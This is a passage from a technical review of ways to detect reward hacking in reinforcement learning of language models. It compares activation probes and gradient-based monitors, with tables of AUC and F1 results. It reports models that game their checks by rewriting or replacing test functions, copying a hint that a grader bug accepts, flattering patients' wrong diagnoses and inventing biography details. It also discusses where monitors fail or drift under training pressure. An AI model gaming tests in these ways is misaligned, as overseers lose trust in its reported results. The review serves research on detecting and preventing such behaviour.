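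As Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B learned to rewrite their tests, the average shortcut score rose with the hack rate, but it stayed flat in runs without the loophole. Scores along the directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking much less closely.

The AUC is the probability that a random hack scores higher than a random non-hack, so chance is 0.5. The shortcut direction had an AUC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. The 0.97 appears to combine rollouts from the whole run. Successful hacks came mostly late in training, so any measure that drifted over time could have separated them from earlier attempts. Scores stayed flat in runs without the loophole, which is evidence against this explanation, but an AUC for the last steps alone would better test whether the direction is reliable late in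 training.

The study based its reward penalty on this score. For each rollout, it calculated how many standard deviations, z, the shortcut score was above the group's average. If z was positive, it multiplied the reward by

1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

with α = 2 in the main experiments, and GRPO then computed advantages from the modified rewards. The published description takes the score from the last token of the prompt, which can't be right. All rollouts in a group would then have the same score, and the penalty would never apply. The score presumably came from the response.

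Suppose, in the group of five hacks and three honest solutions, every hack has a shortcut score of 1 and every honest solution scores 0. Each hack then has z = 0.77, which lowers its reward from 1 to −0.37, while the honest solutions keep their full reward. The advantages change from zero to −0.77 for hacks and +1.29 for honest solutions, so training can now favour the honest ones.

This formula works less well when all the rollouts in a group behave alike. With α = 2, a rollout just below the group's average score keeps its full reward, and one just above the average loses all of it. In a group of eight hacks, or eight honest solutions, tiny differences in score would therefore create advantages as large as usual. A probe with a fixed threshold could flag all eight hacks, but this penalty only ranks them against one another.

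The activation penalty still worked well on four small models. It reduced the hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. A penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's judgement reduced those rates to 31.6% and 23.6%. On two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the activation penalty reduced hack rates from 79.0% to 18.1% and from 75.2% to 16.0%.

### Shifting activations

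A probe trained before reinforcement learning stays the same while the network changes. The shortcut direction barely moved during training, but activations can change a lot. In a 2026 forum experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, GRPO training on arithmetic changed the model's weights by about 0.03% and its activations on the same text by up to 25% in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size changed activations in the deep layers by roughly a hundredth as much.

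Both results can be true. If training moves the activations of every text by the same vector u, the difference between any two texts is unchanged, so a direction calculated from these differences stays the same. But every probe score changes by w · u. The probe would still rank hacks above honest solutions, but with a threshold set before training, it might flag nearly everything or almost nothing. The overseer could correct this by resetting the threshold using responses known to be honest.

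Running each finished rollout through a frozen copy of the original model avoids the shift, because the same text always gets the same score. But the frozen copy's activations show how the original model processes the text, not how the policy produced it, a limitation that matters most for implicit hacks.

A frozen copy of the original model might also help gradient fingerprints, though this is untested. If the original model hacked 1% of the time at the deciding token, the score for a hack at that token would have length 1.40 in the frozen copy, compared with 0.014 in a policy that hacks 99% of the time.

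### Response length and uniform behaviour

Responses often become longer or shorter during reinforcement learning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple probes that averaged activations over the whole response or used only the last token were highly sensitive to these changes. Averaging dilutes a short hack. Twenty tokens that rewrite a test make up 10% of a 200-token response but only 2.5% of an 800-token one. Wong and colleagues instead used a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and found it robust to length. Gradient fingerprints have a similar dilution problem.

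Activation monitors can also fail when behaviour is uniform. Clustering activations failed at the same step as GRIFT, when 92% of the maths responses were hacks. A trained probe doesn't need honest rollouts in the current batch, so a high hack rate doesn't change the score it gives a response.

The hack rate affects how much an overseer can infer from a flag or its absence, just as it affects an F1 score. The published scores of one coding probe from Wong and colleagues imply that it flags roughly 92% of hacks and 6% of honest responses. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, the probe flags about 9 hacks and 59 honest responses, so only 13% of its flags are correct. If instead 10 of 1,000 are honest, it leaves about 9 honest responses and 79 hacks unflagged, so only 11% of the unflagged rollouts are honest.

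### Probes in three environments

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three environments with loopholes, using ten random seeds for each method. In the coding environment, the model could replace the test function. In medical chat, it earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in biography writing, it could raise its reward by inventing details.

One kind of probe was trained on existing data about a related behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy. The other was trained on labelled responses from the environment it was tested in, including hacks from three fully trained policies. Their AUCs on held-out responses from each environment were as follows.

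| Environment | Probe trained on related data | Probe trained in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Medical chat | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column is the best available evidence that activations can still separate hacks from honest responses at the end of training. But the test data also included responses from the original model, which almost never hacked in the coding environment, so part of a probe's score could have come from detecting which model wrote a response.

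The forum experiment on gradient routing without labelled rollouts shows a real risk that a direction meant to detect hacking will detect something else. In an early version, the experimenter inserted hacks from another source into Qwen3-4B's training batches, while the honest solutions came from the policy itself. When used as the monitor for gradient routing, a direction built from hacks and honest solutions reduced hacking to zero, but so did one built from pairs of texts about vampires and werewolves. Both directions had probably separated the inserted text from the policy's own.

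The same question arises for a monitor that Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao built from sparse autoencoders in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026). They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward-hacking examples. The monitor learned to distinguish a version trained on no hacking examples from one trained only on hacking examples, so its labels described the model version rather than the individual response.

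The monitor generalised to mixtures it hadn't seen. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of individual answers, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 for every version trained on some hacking data. The share of hacks probably differed between versions, so we can't tell from these scores whether the signal grew or faded as hacking became more common. The experiment also varied the amount of hacking data, not the stage of reinforcement learning.

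Wilhelm and colleagues found that the timing of the signal within a response depended on the model. In Llama, it was strongest early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it increased towards the end. A probe that covered only the first part of each response could work well on Llama but miss hacks on Qwen.

### Using a probe during training

In a preliminary benchmark of the coding environment, with three runs per method, penalising rollouts flagged by a probe prevented hacking in every run. The probe was trained on labelled responses to similar problems. In the larger study, penalties based on a probe trained on related data failed in most runs, while a probe trained in the same environment again suppressed hacking. The preliminary benchmark had too few runs to show how much the result depended on the probe's training data.

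Training against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. Wong and colleagues checked for this by scoring the same responses with the trained policy and the original model. When they used the probe only to drop flagged rollouts, without penalising them, the two sets of scores showed no drift, though the policy still learned to hack in some runs.

A probe can also miss hacks that differ from its training examples. In the biography environment, a probe that had caught 68% of hacks in advance caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The probe also influenced what the policy learned in these runs, so the drop doesn't show how a passive monitor would have performed.

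Dropping rollouts brings back the problem of vanishing advantages. If a probe removed all five hacks from the group of eight, the three honest solutions would have equal rewards and therefore zero advantages, so the policy would learn nothing from the group. Wong and colleagues note that heavy filtering shrinks the effective batch in this way.

Even filtering with perfect labels doesn't always prevent hacking. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every successful hack from training, four of ten coding runs still learned to hack. Their definition of a hack excluded failed attempts to replace the test function and correct solutions that replaced it unnecessarily. Both kinds of response stayed in the training data, so the policy could keep learning to replace the test function.

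### Activations and gradients on the same rollouts

The forum experiment on Qwen3-4B is the most direct test of the two signals apart from GRIFT's comparison with hidden activations. After removing the inserted hacks, the experimenter saved the first checkpoint that produced at least one hack and one correct solution. He built directions from activations and from weight gradients, then used each to classify held-out rollouts.

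The score was a version of F1 that gives precision P more weight than recall R:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A detector with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 scores 0.67, but swapping those values lowers the score to 0.44. The experimenter wanted a monitor for gradient routing and assumed that wrongly flagging honest solutions would do more harm than missing some hacks. The activations in this table come from the *residual stream*, the running total of the layers' outputs.

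| Data used to build the direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Hand-written pairs of hacks and honest solutions | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Pairs written by the model | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Pairs about vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Activations did better than gradients with true labels and with hand-written pairs. Gradients did better by 0.11 with the model's own pairs, but they led by the same 0.11 with the vampire pairs, which contain no information about hacking. The advantage of gradients without labels may therefore have little to do with hacking. The best score without true labels, 0.45, came from the adapter's output, which needs only a forward pass.

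These differences are all tentative because they come from one experimenter, one checkpoint and a small number of rollouts. The checkpoint was also early, so the comparison doesn't show which signal would last longer.

### When a plain check works as well

The arithmetic experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B also tested whether a probe provides any information beyond what can be learned from reading the output. A bug planted in the grader made it accept the answer produced by treating every minus sign as a plus, and the prompt included that wrong answer as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint.

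A linear probe detected the hack with an AUC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint detected every hack, and the answer's size alone gave an AUC of 0.98. At the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was only 0.565.

The experimenter then required each response to show several lines of working, so that a successful hack would have to look like an honest solution. No lasting hack emerged, and the model's true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. He concluded that hacks tend to be obvious in tasks with checkable answers, and that the subtle ones that would justify a probe rarely appear.

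This is a fair warning about detectors tested only on obvious hacks, whether they use gradients or activations. The general conclusion is too strong to draw from single runs of one small model. In the maths experiments by Wang and colleagues, a larger model did learn to use a disguised hint while writing plausible derivations. The overseer would need to know about the hint to run a simple check for that hack.

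### Cost, labels and reliability

A probe needs one forward pass per rollout. A likelihood gradient also needs a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is about three times that of a probe. LESSER, the data-selection method that avoids backpropagation, reduced computation by a similar factor. Ordinary training already includes a backward pass, but it adds up the gradients of many rollouts, so a detector that compares individual rollouts has to compute their gradients separately.

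A probe can use more compute than this suggests, depending on the software. In the preliminary coding benchmark, an ordinary run took about 3 hours on four GPUs. A run with a probe took about 3.5 hours on five, or 46% more GPU time, because a separate GPU had to recompute the activations. The researchers expected that running the probe during generation would avoid much of this extra GPU time. No study has timed the two kinds of monitor on the same system.

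The number of labels used varies more within activation-based and gradient-based monitors than between the two groups. The shortcut direction needed sentence pairs but no labelled rollouts. The same-environment coding probe from Wong and colleagues used roughly 6,300 labelled responses, many of them from runs in which the model had already learned the hack, while GRIFT used 32.

| | Activation monitors | Gradient monitors |
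|---|---|---|
| Computation per rollout | One forward pass | About three times as much |
| Running time on the same system | No measurement | No measurement |
| Labelled rollouts | None for the shortcut direction, about 6,300 for the coding probe | 32 for GRIFT |
| Early, true labels, Qwen3-4B coding | F₀.₅ of 0.69 | F₀.₅ of 0.57 |
| Early, clustering, maths at step 5 | F1 of 0.65 | F1 of 0.77 |
| Early, hack rate known to be below 10% | No measurement | No measurement |
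| Late, clustering, 92% hacks | F1 of 0.20 | F1 of 0.16 |
| Late, test data including hacks from fully trained policies | AUC of 0.98 for the coding probe | No measurement |
| Accuracy at each stage until convergence, with no effect on training | No measurement | No measurement |

Neither family is consistently better early in training. Activations did better than gradients in the forum experiment when true labels were used, but in GRIFT's maths test a labelled classifier on activations did worse than the gradient clusters until the clusters collapsed. Late in training, only activation probes have performed well, but nobody has tested a gradient detector in the same way, with labelled hacks from fully trained policies.

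An overseer could run a probe on every rollout and compute gradients only when the probe is uncertain. If the probe were uncertain about a tenth of rollouts, this would take about as much computation as 1.3 forward passes per rollout, compared with 3 for computing every gradient. Combining the monitors would help only if they made different mistakes, which none of these experiments measured.
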